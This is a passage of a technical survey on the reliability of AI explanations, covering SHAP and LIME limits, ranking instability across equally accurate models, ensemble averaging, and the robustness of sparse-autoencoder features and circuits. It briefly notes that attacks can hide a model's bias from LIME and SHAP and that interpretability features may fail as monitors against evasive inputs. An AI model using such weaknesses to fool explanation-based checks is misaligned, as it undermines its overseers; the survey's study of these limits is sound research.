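Suppose the applicant wants to predict whether saving more would raise her score. If she thinks models A and B are equally likely, her chance of predicting correctly is 0.5 both before and after she reads the attribution, so the attribution doesn't help her. If she instead knows that the bank uses either C or D, with equal probability, reading the attribution raises her chance from 0.5 to 1, because the attribution is −0.30 for one model and 0 for the other. She could still tell C from D if the attribution were off by 0.1 in either direction.

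An imprecise attribution can therefore be informative where a precise one is useless, depending on which models she considers possible. The worst-case theorem does not rule out that SHAP can be useful to someone with prior knowledge about the model, but the user must already have that knowledge, because the attribution cannot provide it. An uncertainty estimate that addressed her question would give the probability that saving another $1,000 raises her score. When she cannot tell whether the model is A or B, that probability would be 50%, however exact the attribution is.

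Guo and colleagues also apply their measure to a question about the patient rather than the model, in which a physician uses a chest X-ray and a model's prediction to decide whether to do a biopsy. Using the patient's data as well as possible would raise the expected payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the best payoff achievable without any data. On their own, SHAP and LIME explanations captured less of this improvement than showing a similar case did, and every kind of explanation fell well short of the full improvement.

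Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the patient's data and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows how they relate to the disease. Explanations can help people only by making that information easier to use. But a meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite, covering 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve the quality of decisions.

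### Questions about the model and questions about the world

The local questions that Bilodeau and colleagues consider are all about the model, and enough queries can answer them. But people often use attributions to find causes of disease or to check whether a model has learned something sensible. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that even complete knowledge of the model's function is not enough for these purposes.

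Their main evidence concerns suppressor variables, which improve a prediction although they are statistically unrelated to its target. In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. Suppose a patient's excess pressure is the severity of the disease plus 0.5 for every year over 40. The best model subtracts the age term, so it correctly predicts a severity of 5 for a 60-year-old with an excess of 15. With a healthy 40-year-old as the baseline, pressure gets an attribution of 15 and age gets −10, and a reader could easily conclude that age protects against the disease.

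Direct queries give the same impression. If someone changes the age in the file to 50 and leaves the pressure alone, the predicted severity rises to 10. But a real 50-year-old with the same disease would also have a lower pressure, so the model would still predict 5. The queries correctly show how editing the file changes the prediction, but not how the prediction would change if the patient's age were actually different.

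Haufe and colleagues propose that attributions used in this way should be significant only for features that are statistically associated with the target. They report that the gradient, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all violate this condition. Whether that is a failure depends on the user's purpose. An engineer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know that the model relies on age, since removing it would make the predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers have such needs, and conclude that no single method can serve every purpose.

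They therefore want researchers to establish what users need to know, turn it into a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it against known answers. Robustness and calibrated uncertainty come last, as improvements to a method that already gives correct explanations. This order helps researchers avoid carefully estimating the uncertainty of an irrelevant number. But the steps may be less separate than the order implies, because a bound on a model's curvature limits how much its gradient can change and also determines how far from the input an attribution can be trusted to give the right direction.

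## Equally accurate models that rank features in opposite orders

The theorems on recourse and on SHAP concern explanations of one fixed model. Retraining adds another problem because many models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest achievable error.

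Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, this effect prevents any ranking of features by importance from agreeing with every good model, staying the same after retraining and avoiding ties all at once.

### A proof in four lines

Let φ_j(f) be the importance of feature j in model f, typically the average absolute SHAP value over many inputs. A ranking is faithful to f if it never places feature k above feature j when φ_j(f) > φ_k(f). It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair. This completeness is unrelated to that of SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

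The theorem assumes that two good models, f and f′, order some pair of features oppositely:

φ_j(f) > φ_k(f) and φ_k(f′) > φ_j(f′)

Suppose a ranking is faithful to both models, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it places either j above k or k above j. Because it is stable, it uses that order for both models. Placing j above k contradicts f′, and placing k above j contradicts f, so no such ranking exists.

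The two formulas from the tax example, 0.1 × income and 0.25 × tax, are such a pair. They give every real applicant the same score, but SHAP with marginal removal attributes the score only to income under the first formula and only to tax under the second.

Here, a ranking is useful if it is complete and faithful to each model. Stability is easy to achieve if either property is dropped. Alphabetical order is stable and complete but not faithful to every model, while a tie among all features is stable and contradicts no model but is incomplete. The paper's printed definition of faithfulness is stricter, because it requires the ranking to place feature j above feature k whenever the model does. Under that definition, a tie would be unfaithful, so faithfulness and stability would conflict even without completeness. The two definitions are equivalent for complete rankings, so the theorem holds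 under both.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and concede that the most general form of the argument is a one-line observation. The proof assumes only that the two conflicting models exist. It is harder to determine when they do.

### Correlation makes disagreement cheap

Suppose swapping two features' columns does not change the distribution of the data. If a model gives these features unequal importance, swapping the two inputs produces a model that is equally accurate on average but has their importances exchanged.

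This argument does not require the features to be correlated. Correlation matters because it determines how unequal the importances can be before the model loses accuracy. Take a linear model with two features, each with variance 1, whose true weights are both 1. If a model uses the weights 1 + δ and 1 − δ instead, and the correlation is ρ, its mean squared error rises by

2δ²(1 − ρ)

If we tolerate an increase of 0.02, δ can be at most 0.1 when the features are uncorrelated. When the correlation is 0.98, δ can be as large as 0.71, so one good model may have weights of 1.71 and 0.29 while another has weights of 0.29 and 1.71.

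If the true weights are 1.5 and 0.5, reversing their order requires a shift of more than 0.5. This raises the error by at least 0.5 if the features are uncorrelated, but by as little as 0.01 if their correlation is 0.98. Large disagreements between accurate models are therefore most likely when two features are strongly correlated and similarly important. On a breast cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues found that the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, changed order in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, which had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly differed in importance, changed order in 2%. On a dataset of 32,581 real loans, no correlated pair was unstable, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more.

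Conditional removal avoids the problem in the tax example because it gives income and tax equal credit under both formulas. It does not solve the problem in general, because when two interchangeable features are not perfectly correlated, a model can still give them unequal conditional importance, and swapping those two inputs in the model reverses their ranking. The paper's experiment on this point is uninformative because the SHAP software it used fills in removed features from background data, as marginal removal does.

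The paper's quantitative results rest on further axioms, mostly about gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The feature that the first tree happens to choose receives much of the importance that could have gone to features correlated with it. Under the axioms, its importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times theirs, or 5.3 times at a correlation ρ of 0.9. The measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Lean verifies that the formula follows from the axioms, but it cannot test whether real trees satisfy them.

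### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets using XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, and changed only the random seed between models. They examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, three or more of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

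A single unstable pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable, even if neither feature is important. Datasets with more features therefore fail more often. Of those with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of the rest. The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose true rate of disagreement is 10%. But the test also flags some pairs it shouldn't. A pair with a true rate of 5% fails 7.5% of the time, so if a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, it would have about a 79% chance of being labelled unstable.

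The survey did not include neural networks, but the researchers trained 20 small ones on the breast cancer data. Of the 435 pairs of features, 87% were unstable, compared with 37% for XGBoost. SHAP values for neural networks are estimated from random samples, so the researchers also recomputed them 20 times for a single network. Only 11% of pairs were unstable across these runs, and 4% with larger samples, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks. Correlation probably does not explain all of the instability. By the paper's count, about 69% of the pairs belong to correlated groups, so at least 79 of the 380 unstable pairs lie outside those groups.

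In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on electrocardiograms (ECGs). They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnostic tasks on about 870,000 recordings, changing only the random initial weights. All the networks were accurate. The researchers then compared different networks' saliency maps for the same recording, using 12 attribution methods. The average correlation was about 0.52, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Neighbouring points in an ECG are strongly correlated, so the disagreement fits the theory, but the study did not test whether this correlation caused it.

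The correlation depended heavily on the method: it was 0.29 for Guided GradCAM and 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Some of SmoothGrad's agreement may have little to do with what the networks learned, because its maps kept part of their pattern after Arends and colleagues randomised all the weights. But disturbing the points that SmoothGrad ranked highest harmed the predictions more than disturbing the top points from any other method, so its maps identify points that the networks use.

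How much explanations differ can also depend on the source of randomness in training. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks, varying one source at a time: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or the units that dropout switches off. They compared explanations only where two networks predicted the same class. On tabular data, the networks' most important features generally overlapped least when the initial weights varied. On images, the three sources differed much less in their effect.

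Coarser explanations can be more reproducible. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which explains networks that plan delivery routes, retrained networks agreed on the most important location about half the time, but on the most important family of features in 63% to 99% of cases, depending on the network's design. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that its statistics, which summarise attributions over whole regions of an image, are highly stable across seeds.

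### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains M models from different seeds, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports a tie when two averages are too close to separate.

The number of models needed depends on two quantities. Let Δ be the true gap between two features' average importances, and let σ be the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between them. Averaging over M models reduces this noise to σ/√M. If the noise is roughly normal, the averages have the wrong order with probability

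Φ(−Δ√M / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this probability at or below 5% requires Δ√M / σ to be at least 1.645. Squaring both sides gives

M ≥ 2.71 σ² / Δ²

If the noise is twice the gap, the formula gives 2.71 × 4 = 10.84, so 11 models are enough, whereas a single model would get the order wrong 31% of the time. If the noise is ten times the gap, the bank needs 271 models. If the gap is zero, no number of models can establish an order, and the correct answer is a tie.

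In practice nobody knows the gap or the noise in advance, so the paper suggests estimating them from five models, which gives only a very rough guide. When the noise is twice the gap, a typical error in the estimated gap can make the formula call for anywhere from 4 models to almost 1,000. The paper's rule for ties is also stricter than the formula. It reports a tie unless the average gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and with 11 models the gap in this example averages 1.66 standard errors. The bank would need about 32 models to have an 80% chance of reporting an order instead of a tie.

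For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, the gap is about 0.15 times the noise, so the formula requires about 120 models. The researchers report that averages over 25 models changed order 30% of the time, but that averages over 50 never did. The second result is probably an artefact, because they had only 50 models and every set of 50 was therefore the same. The formula predicts that averages over 50 models will give the wrong order about 14% of the time.

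Averaging helps most when individual models disagree most. In a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), averaging raised a stability score from 0.34 to 0.93 on the breast cancer data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house prices.

Average attributions can also suggest an order between features that are tied, if nobody checks for ties. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) trained five networks on artificial data in which two features had symmetric roles. Their average attributions were 4.65 and 3.90, which made one feature seem more important. Four of the five networks agreed with that order, but the one that disagreed had the second-lowest error. The paper recommends keeping only the comparisons on which every good model agrees. In this example, that leaves the two symmetric features unranked relative to each other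 but still ranks both above the other two features.

As the number of models grows, they are less likely to all agree, but averages over them become more precise. When the noise is twice the gap, 11 models all agree on the correct order less than 2% of the time. Requiring unanimity suits someone who needs a statement that holds for every acceptable model, while averaging shows what such models typically do.

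Averaging gives up completeness, and with it some information about individual models. A single model ranks five interchangeable features in one of 120 possible orders, but averaging leaves them tied. The order varies randomly between models, but it is still a fact about each one. Because DASH averages absolute values, it also loses the direction of each effect, so a loan applicant cannot tell whether a feature raised or lowered her score. One corrupted model can shift the average by any amount. The median is less sensitive to corrupted models, but requires about 57% more models for the same precision.

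Caraker and colleagues give DASH a perfect faithfulness score on interchangeable features, because a tie doesn't contradict any model. A report that tied every feature would get the same score, so DASH's value depends on the pairs it still ranks.

### Does this count against explaining one deployed model?

One objection to reporting a tie is that a deployed model has fixed weights, so an exact attribution method gives it the same ranking every time. What other models would have done is irrelevant to how this one works. If the bank's formula is 0.1 × income, reporting a tie between income and tax would mislead an engineer who is checking the code. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking, and for debugging they recommend reporting it with a warning about instability.

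This answer also weakens their claim that using SHAP to check for discrimination by proxy amounts to a coin flip when another feature is equally important and strongly correlated with the proxy. That claim describes what happens across retrained models. An auditor with access to the deployed model examines the model that makes the decisions, and its reliance on the proxy does not depend on what training with another seed would have produced.

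Disagreement between equally accurate models can matter because people often use an explanation to support a broader claim. Laberge and colleagues point out that contradictory explanations are a problem for anyone who wants to understand the process behind the data. A medical researcher who names perimeter as a key predictor of cancer is making a claim about tumours, but a model trained with a different random seed might have led her to name area. Arends and colleagues raise the same doubt about using saliency maps to discover new signs of disease.

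A loan applicant may need the broader claim too. In a simulation with five correlated income features, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the bank used. Each reason could be correct for the model that produced it. But an applicant who plans to reapply in two years will probably face a retrained model, so she needs to know whether the reason is likely to still apply.

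So the instability is a reason to doubt claims about the data or future models, but not a correct description of the present model. A bank can bring these two kinds of claim closer together by deploying the average of its models. Laberge and colleagues note that for linear attribution methods such as SHAP, the attribution of an averaged model equals the average of the separate models' attributions. The average of the bank's two formulas is 0.05 × income + 0.125 × tax. It gives every real applicant the same score as before, and SHAP divides the credit equally between the two features, so the tie now accurately describes the deployed model.

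Even for a fixed model, the explanation can vary if the explanation method involves training. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break a language model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half of these features reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same language model with a different random seed.

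### What the spread across models measures

When an explanation is meant as a claim about the data, disagreement between equally accurate models is epistemic uncertainty about that explanation, because the available data are not enough to determine which model is right. Apicella and colleagues cite evidence that explanations agree more with more training data, as expected if the uncertainty is epistemic.

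More data does not always determine the order. In the linear example with two true weights of 1, more data brings both estimates closer to 1, but each is still equally likely to be the larger. For income and tax, no amount of data will determine the weights unless some applicants pay tax at a different rate.

An ensemble gives two different error bars for this uncertainty. The standard deviation σ measures how much the difference in importance varies from one model to another, and it does not shrink as the ensemble grows. The standard error σ/√M measures how precisely an ensemble of M models estimates the average difference, so it shrinks as models are added. When σ is twice the average difference, the next retrained model has a 31% chance of reversing the order, no matter how many models the bank has already trained. The applicant who plans to reapply needs this figure, because the standard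 error would make her advice look much more reliable than it is. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting either the standard deviation across models or how often each feature ranks among the most important.

The estimate covers only the kinds of variation that the ensemble includes. XGBoost can run without random sampling of rows or features, and all 50 models that Caraker and colleagues trained this way gave identical rankings, so an ensemble of them would show no uncertainty. When the researchers trained each model on a different random 80% of the rows, 45 pairs became unstable. Laberge and colleagues warn that ensembles of independently trained models may understate how much the explanation can vary. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds further disagreement between equally accurate models of different types, which retraining a single type cannot reveal. An ensemble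 meant to support a claim about the data should therefore vary the training sample and the type of model as well as the seed.

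## Language-model features under paraphrase

The explanations considered so far score a model's inputs or suggest changes to them. For large language models, researchers often instead list the concepts that seem to be active inside the network as it processes a sentence. The theorems on recourse and SHAP do not cover such lists, but experiments show a similar weakness in them, since slightly rewording a sentence can replace many of the listed concepts.

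### Reading concepts from a stand-in network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each layer represents every token as a vector of numbers called activations (768 in the smallest GPT-2 model). A single activation is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated kinds of text.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations h as a much longer list of features z, only a few of which are active at once:

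z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Vz + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c so that ĥ is close to h while most entries of z are zero. One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active on a typical token. A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts the output of a layer's multi-layer perceptron from the perceptron's input, instead of reconstructing its own input. The multi-layer perceptron is the part of the layer that processes each token separately.

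Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it, and a person interprets a token by reading the labels of its most active features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by mid-2024 researchers could extract features in this way from models with billions of parameters. The labels describe the autoencoder or transcoder, so they are informative about the language model only if the autoencoder or transcoder matches it closely.

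### Three strengths of paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested autoencoders and transcoders for five families of open-weight models. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word with many meanings in each, and reworded the text before it. The mildest paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, a stronger one replaced every content word, and in the strongest, a language model rephrased the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features at the chosen word before and after the rewording.

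Their measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 10 features have 30 different features between them, so their index is 0.33. These are the results for the worst layer of each model:

| Model and stand-in | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
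| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An index of 0.62 means that about 15 of the 20 features survived, 0.27 means 8 or 9, and 0.05 means about 2. The transcoder was more robust on GPT-2 and the autoencoder was more robust on Gemma 2, so neither type of stand-in is consistently better.

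The table's figures are closer to a worst case than to what a reader would see after changing one word. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activations that its paraphrases produced, drew the smallest box containing them all, and searched the box, rather than the paraphrases themselves, for a point with low overlap. The box lets every activation vary independently, so it includes combinations that perhaps no sentence produces. In GPT-2's sixth layer, an average of 8,433 features could become active somewhere in the box, compared with the 74 that were active originally.

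Even ordinary rewording clearly changes which features are most active. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model replace one word of each input with a synonym, without trying to alter the features. On average, 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, depending on the model and autoencoder. The synonyms never switched off any of the few strongest features that the study tracked, so the changes were among weaker ones.

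Some of this turnover comes from the cut-off. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the largest features. In one of its examples, changing "favorite color" to "most cherished color", along with other small edits, moved a feature from rank 128 to rank 205 and out of the active set, by a margin of only 0.035. Any list of top features must change abruptly at some point as the activations vary, unless it is the same for every input. Reporting each feature's strength would avoid these abrupt changes in an autoencoder with ReLU units, because its features vary continuously with the activations.

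### When the model changes too

A faithful explanation should sometimes change under paraphrase because the model's behaviour sometimes does. Ladner and Althoff found that the model's next-token prediction changed for 21% of paraphrases that swapped one word for a synonym. They therefore expect stable features only from a robust model.

This cannot easily explain the whole effect. If the features had changed completely in 21% of cases and not at all in the others, the average overlap would have been 0.79, but the GPT-2 autoencoder averaged 0.37 across its layers. The comparison is loose, though, because the 21% refers to real paraphrases, while the search could pick points in the box where the prediction would change too. The experiment therefore does not isolate cases where only the explanation changes.

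Li and colleagues came closer to doing so by training linear probes, simple classifiers applied to the language model's activations, to detect one broad property of a text, such as whether a review is positive. They then searched for single-token changes that disrupted the autoencoder's features as much as possible. The probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often after these changes than before, so the model still represented the property when many of the features had changed. But a probe for one property cannot show that everything else in the activations stayed the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the features may be unsuitable for monitoring models without further processing to remove noise.

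### A bound from each side

The search gives only an upper bound on the lowest overlap. For a lower bound, Ladner and Althoff use a verifier, a program that proves statements about every point in the box. Before the ReLU, each feature is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, so the verifier can compute its exact minimum and maximum over the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 other features can reach its minimum.

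Suppose we list the top two of three features, and the original list is A and B. Within the box, A ranges from 7 to 9, B from 5 to 6.5, and C from 4.5 to 6. Neither B nor C can reach 7, so A always stays on the list. But A and C can both reach B's minimum of 5, so the test doesn't guarantee that B stays. The test can be too pessimistic because it uses each range separately. If C always equals B minus 0.5, C can never overtake B, but the test still gives B no guarantee.

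If S of the top K features are certain to stay, then

Jaccard index ≥ S / (2K − S)

For the autoencoder on GPT-2's sixth layer, the verifier could guarantee only 2 to 3 of the 20 features, even after the researchers retrained the autoencoder to be more robust. This gives a lower bound of 0.05 to 0.08 on the overlap. The lowest overlap in the box lies between this bound and the value the search finds.

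A stand-in that always activated the same features would have a perfect overlap of 1 and be as useless as the bank's form letter. Ladner and Althoff therefore add a faithfulness condition. For an autoencoder, every activation must satisfy

|hᵢ − ĥᵢ| ≤ δ for all h in the box

For a transcoder, the same limit applies to the difference between its output and the multi-layer perceptron's. A stand-in is faithful if δ is small.

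In GPT-2's first layers, the verifier proved fairly small error bounds, below 1 for the autoencoder at layer 1, but the bounds grew in later layers. The errors found by the search grew too, so the increase was not only due to a weakness of the verifier. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the verifier's error bound, much like the certified training for attributions, reduced the bound by about 90%.

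The remaining bound was about 50 for the median sentence. In the median box, the paraphrases moved each activation at most about 0.7 from the centre, so the guarantee allows errors about 70 times larger than the changes it is meant to cover. The actual errors may be much smaller, but a bound this large is weak evidence that the features describe what the model computes.

The verification also covers only one layer at a time. It compares an autoencoder with the activations it reconstructs, or a transcoder with the perceptron it approximates. It does not trace a sentence through attention and the earlier layers. The box comes from recorded paraphrases, so another rewording could produce activations outside it. Ladner and Althoff propose linking the layers by proving that every output of one block falls inside the next block's box. At GPT-2's sixth layer, the boxes are about five times too small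 for this.

### Proofs about circuits

Another way to explain a network is to find a circuit, a small set of its components that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. To test a candidate, researchers replace the activations of all the other components, usually with zeros or averages, and check whether the output stays about the same. A circuit that passes this test may fail if they use other replacement values.

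Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a circuit's output to stay within a set tolerance for every combination of values that the omitted components can take over a whole range of inputs. The complete network passes trivially because it omits nothing, so a circuit must also be small to be useful. Their algorithm starts with the complete network, tries removing one component at a time, and keeps each removal only if a verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the requirement.

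On a CIFAR-10 image classifier, only 46% of the circuits found by inserting zeros and 33% of those found by inserting averages met this requirement. All of the circuits found with the verifier met it, as the algorithm guarantees. These proven circuits were hardly any larger, averaging 65.6 components compared with 65.1 for zeros and 64.1 for averages, but each took about 5,400 seconds to compute instead of 0.1. The networks were small vision models, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

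Removing components one at a time can also leave useless parts in a circuit. If two components have equal and opposite effects on the output, removing either one changes the output, so both seem essential, but removing both changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that their algorithm avoids this problem under certain conditions on the ranges of inputs and activations.

### How much robustness to require

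Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, explain a model by splitting its weights, rather than its activations, into simple pieces. In a small language model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which about 205 matter for any given token. Ideally, removing any combination of the other pieces, completely or partly, would not change the output. Two pieces that cancel each other out both count as important, because removing only one would change the output.

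The researchers justify this strict requirement with a deliberately bad decomposition. For every training text, one could invent a piece that reproduces the model's output on that text and does nothing on other texts. Keeping only the relevant piece would always give the right output, but the pieces would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Leaving in some irrelevant pieces would normally spoil the output and expose the problem. Robustness here supports faithfulness instead of conflicting with it, and it also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

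Complete robustness is too strict a requirement, however. A network can contain more circuits than neurons, in which case the inactive circuits each add a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a total of around 1. If an adversary removes every circuit with a negative contribution, the remaining 5,000 or so add up to about 50. This changes the output greatly, even though a description that ignores the inactive circuits is accurate for almost every purpose.

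Bushnaq and colleagues limit this effect by making the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it cannot tune them to the noise on a single text. Their decomposition still fails when the search is long enough. The change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence (zero means no change), was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so the longest search made the predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

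The researchers have not settled how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals people would realistically make, and on which texts. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the pieces that matter for biology, which are unlikely to line up with the noise on unrelated texts. This reasoning is sensible for an engineer editing a model, but it gives little reassurance when someone is looking for removals that do line up with the noise.

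### Every allowed change or the typical one

The gap between the verifier's bound and the search's result shows how uncertain we are about a single number, the lowest overlap in the box. It is not an error bar in the usual sense, because more computation can narrow it but more data about paraphrases cannot. If the verifier proves a lower bound of 0.08, the overlap at every point in the box is certified to lie between 0.08 and 1.

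A statistical interval for the overlap can be much narrower than a certified one. Suppose 95 of 100 ordinary paraphrases preserve at least 14 of the 20 features, and the other five preserve between 8 and 13. A 90% interval can start at 14, but a certified interval has to start at 8 or lower. Li and colleagues found a large difference for one Gemma 2 9B autoencoder. Ordinary synonyms preserved 69% of the most active features on average, while the disruptive changes found by deliberate search preserved only 20% to 30%.

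Circuits also have statistical uncertainty. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of inputs, so another sample would give a somewhat different circuit. Testing more inputs reduces this uncertainty, which the paper says researchers seldom report.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) combines the two kinds of guarantee through randomised smoothing. The method runs circuit discovery on many randomly edited versions of a dataset and includes or excludes each component according to how often the runs select it. If the runs agree strongly enough, no edit up to a certain size can change the decision. The level of agreement is estimated from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee has a small probability α of being wrong. This probability comes only from the randomness of the runs, so an adversary who chooses the worst edit within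 the limit cannot increase it.

A researcher who wants to know whether a feature's label usually still applies after rewording needs only the statistical interval, and can estimate it by testing paraphrases. Using features to check text whose author has a reason to evade the check requires the certified interval, which current verifiers cannot provide for a whole language model.

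## Attaching uncertainty estimates to explanations

Statistical error bars are much easier to compute than certified bounds, and several methods attach them to attributions. Suppose our loan applicant's letter gives the contribution of her income as 0.07 ± 0.02. The 0.02 could reflect the limited number of queries used to compute the attribution, uncertainty about the network's weights, or the gap between the bank's model and the best possible one.

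### Noise from too few queries

LIME and KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values, fit a linear model to the outputs at randomly chosen inputs, so two runs can give different attributions for the same prediction. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turn this fit into a Bayesian regression. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, assume that

f(z) = φᵀz + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z)

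Here z is a random variation of the input, φ is the attribution, π(z) is the weight that z gets in the fit, and ε is the error of the linear model. The posterior for φ is a bell-shaped distribution around the ordinary LIME or SHAP attribution, so the method adds an error bar without changing the explanation. For one criminal defendant, the intervals after 100 queries to the model overlapped too much to show which feature was most important, but after 2,000 queries the defendant's sex was clearly the most important.

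The interval for φ shrinks to zero as the queries increase. For a 95% interval, the researchers estimate the total number of queries needed as

N = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/1.96)²)

where s² is the average squared error of the linear fit, π̄ is the average weight and W is the desired width. If s² is 0.01, π̄ is 0.5 and W is 0.05, this gives 123 queries. But W in this formula is really the distance from the centre of the interval to one end, so 123 queries give an interval 0.10 wide. A full width of 0.05 takes 492.

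With more queries, the uncertainty about ε approaches the error of the best linear fit, not zero. For the function |x| at x = 0, many queries would give an attribution of 0 with almost no error bar, although the output rises in both directions. Only the large remaining ε would show that a straight line fits the function poorly.

Slack and colleagues report that their Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP gave explanations that were on average 53% more stable than those of the original methods, and that querying where the fit was most uncertain made the method up to twice as fast. Neither result involves an attack. The attacks that hid a model's bias from LIME and SHAP should also work on the Bayesian versions, because these send the same kind of queries. More queries would then only narrow the uncertainty interval around the false attribution.

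### Sampling the weights

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP explain one fixed model, whereas *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2020) varies the model's weights. Each setting of the weights gives its own attribution, so a posterior over the weights defines a distribution over attributions. The paper applies this idea to layer-wise relevance propagation and reports percentiles for each pixel. For an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout can supply the weight samples. The follow-up, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), extends the idea to any explanation method and summarises the sampled attributions by their intersection, average or union.

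Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, apply the same idea to a network that is already in use. The network takes 640 voltage measurements, covering ten cycles of mains electricity, and identifies one of 15 kinds of disturbance, such as a temporary drop (a sag) or rise (a swell). Their method has four steps:

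1. Fit a Laplace approximation around the trained weights, with an independent bell-shaped distribution for each weight. This takes one pass over the training data.
2. Draw 100 sets of weights from it.
3. For each set, slide a window one cycle long across the waveform, replace the measurements inside it with zeros, and record how much the probability of the true class falls. The attribution of each moment is the average fall over all windows that include it.
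4. Sort the 100 attributions for each moment and report percentiles. The 5th and 95th form a band of roughly 90%.

One explanation needs 7,400 passes through the network, which took 12.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. If a moment has a high value at the 5th percentile, nearly all the sampled networks rely on it.

If we draw one more network from the same distribution, its attribution is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when ranked with the original 100, so it falls between the 5th and 95th of the original values with probability 90/101, or 0.89. This holds even if the Laplace approximation matches the real posterior badly. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested such bands on new draws from the same method and found coverage within 0.024 of its expected value for dropout, Laplace and ensembles.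 A bad posterior would pass this test just as easily, because the test, as they acknowledge, does not compare the bands with a true posterior.

Simulated voltage data allow a better test because the location of each disturbance is known. On five test sets of 1,500 waveforms, the true disturbance contained 67.1% of the total attribution in an ordinary map and 69.1% in the 5th-percentile map. For swells, the share rose from 45% to 61%, but for interruptions it fell slightly. Dropout and an ensemble of five networks both did worse than the ordinary map. The *Unified Framework* experiments used a smaller network and averaged the attributions. There, the ensemble's maps overlapped most with the true disturbances, and Laplace brought almost no improvement. The best source of samples therefore depends on the network and on how the attributions are summarized.

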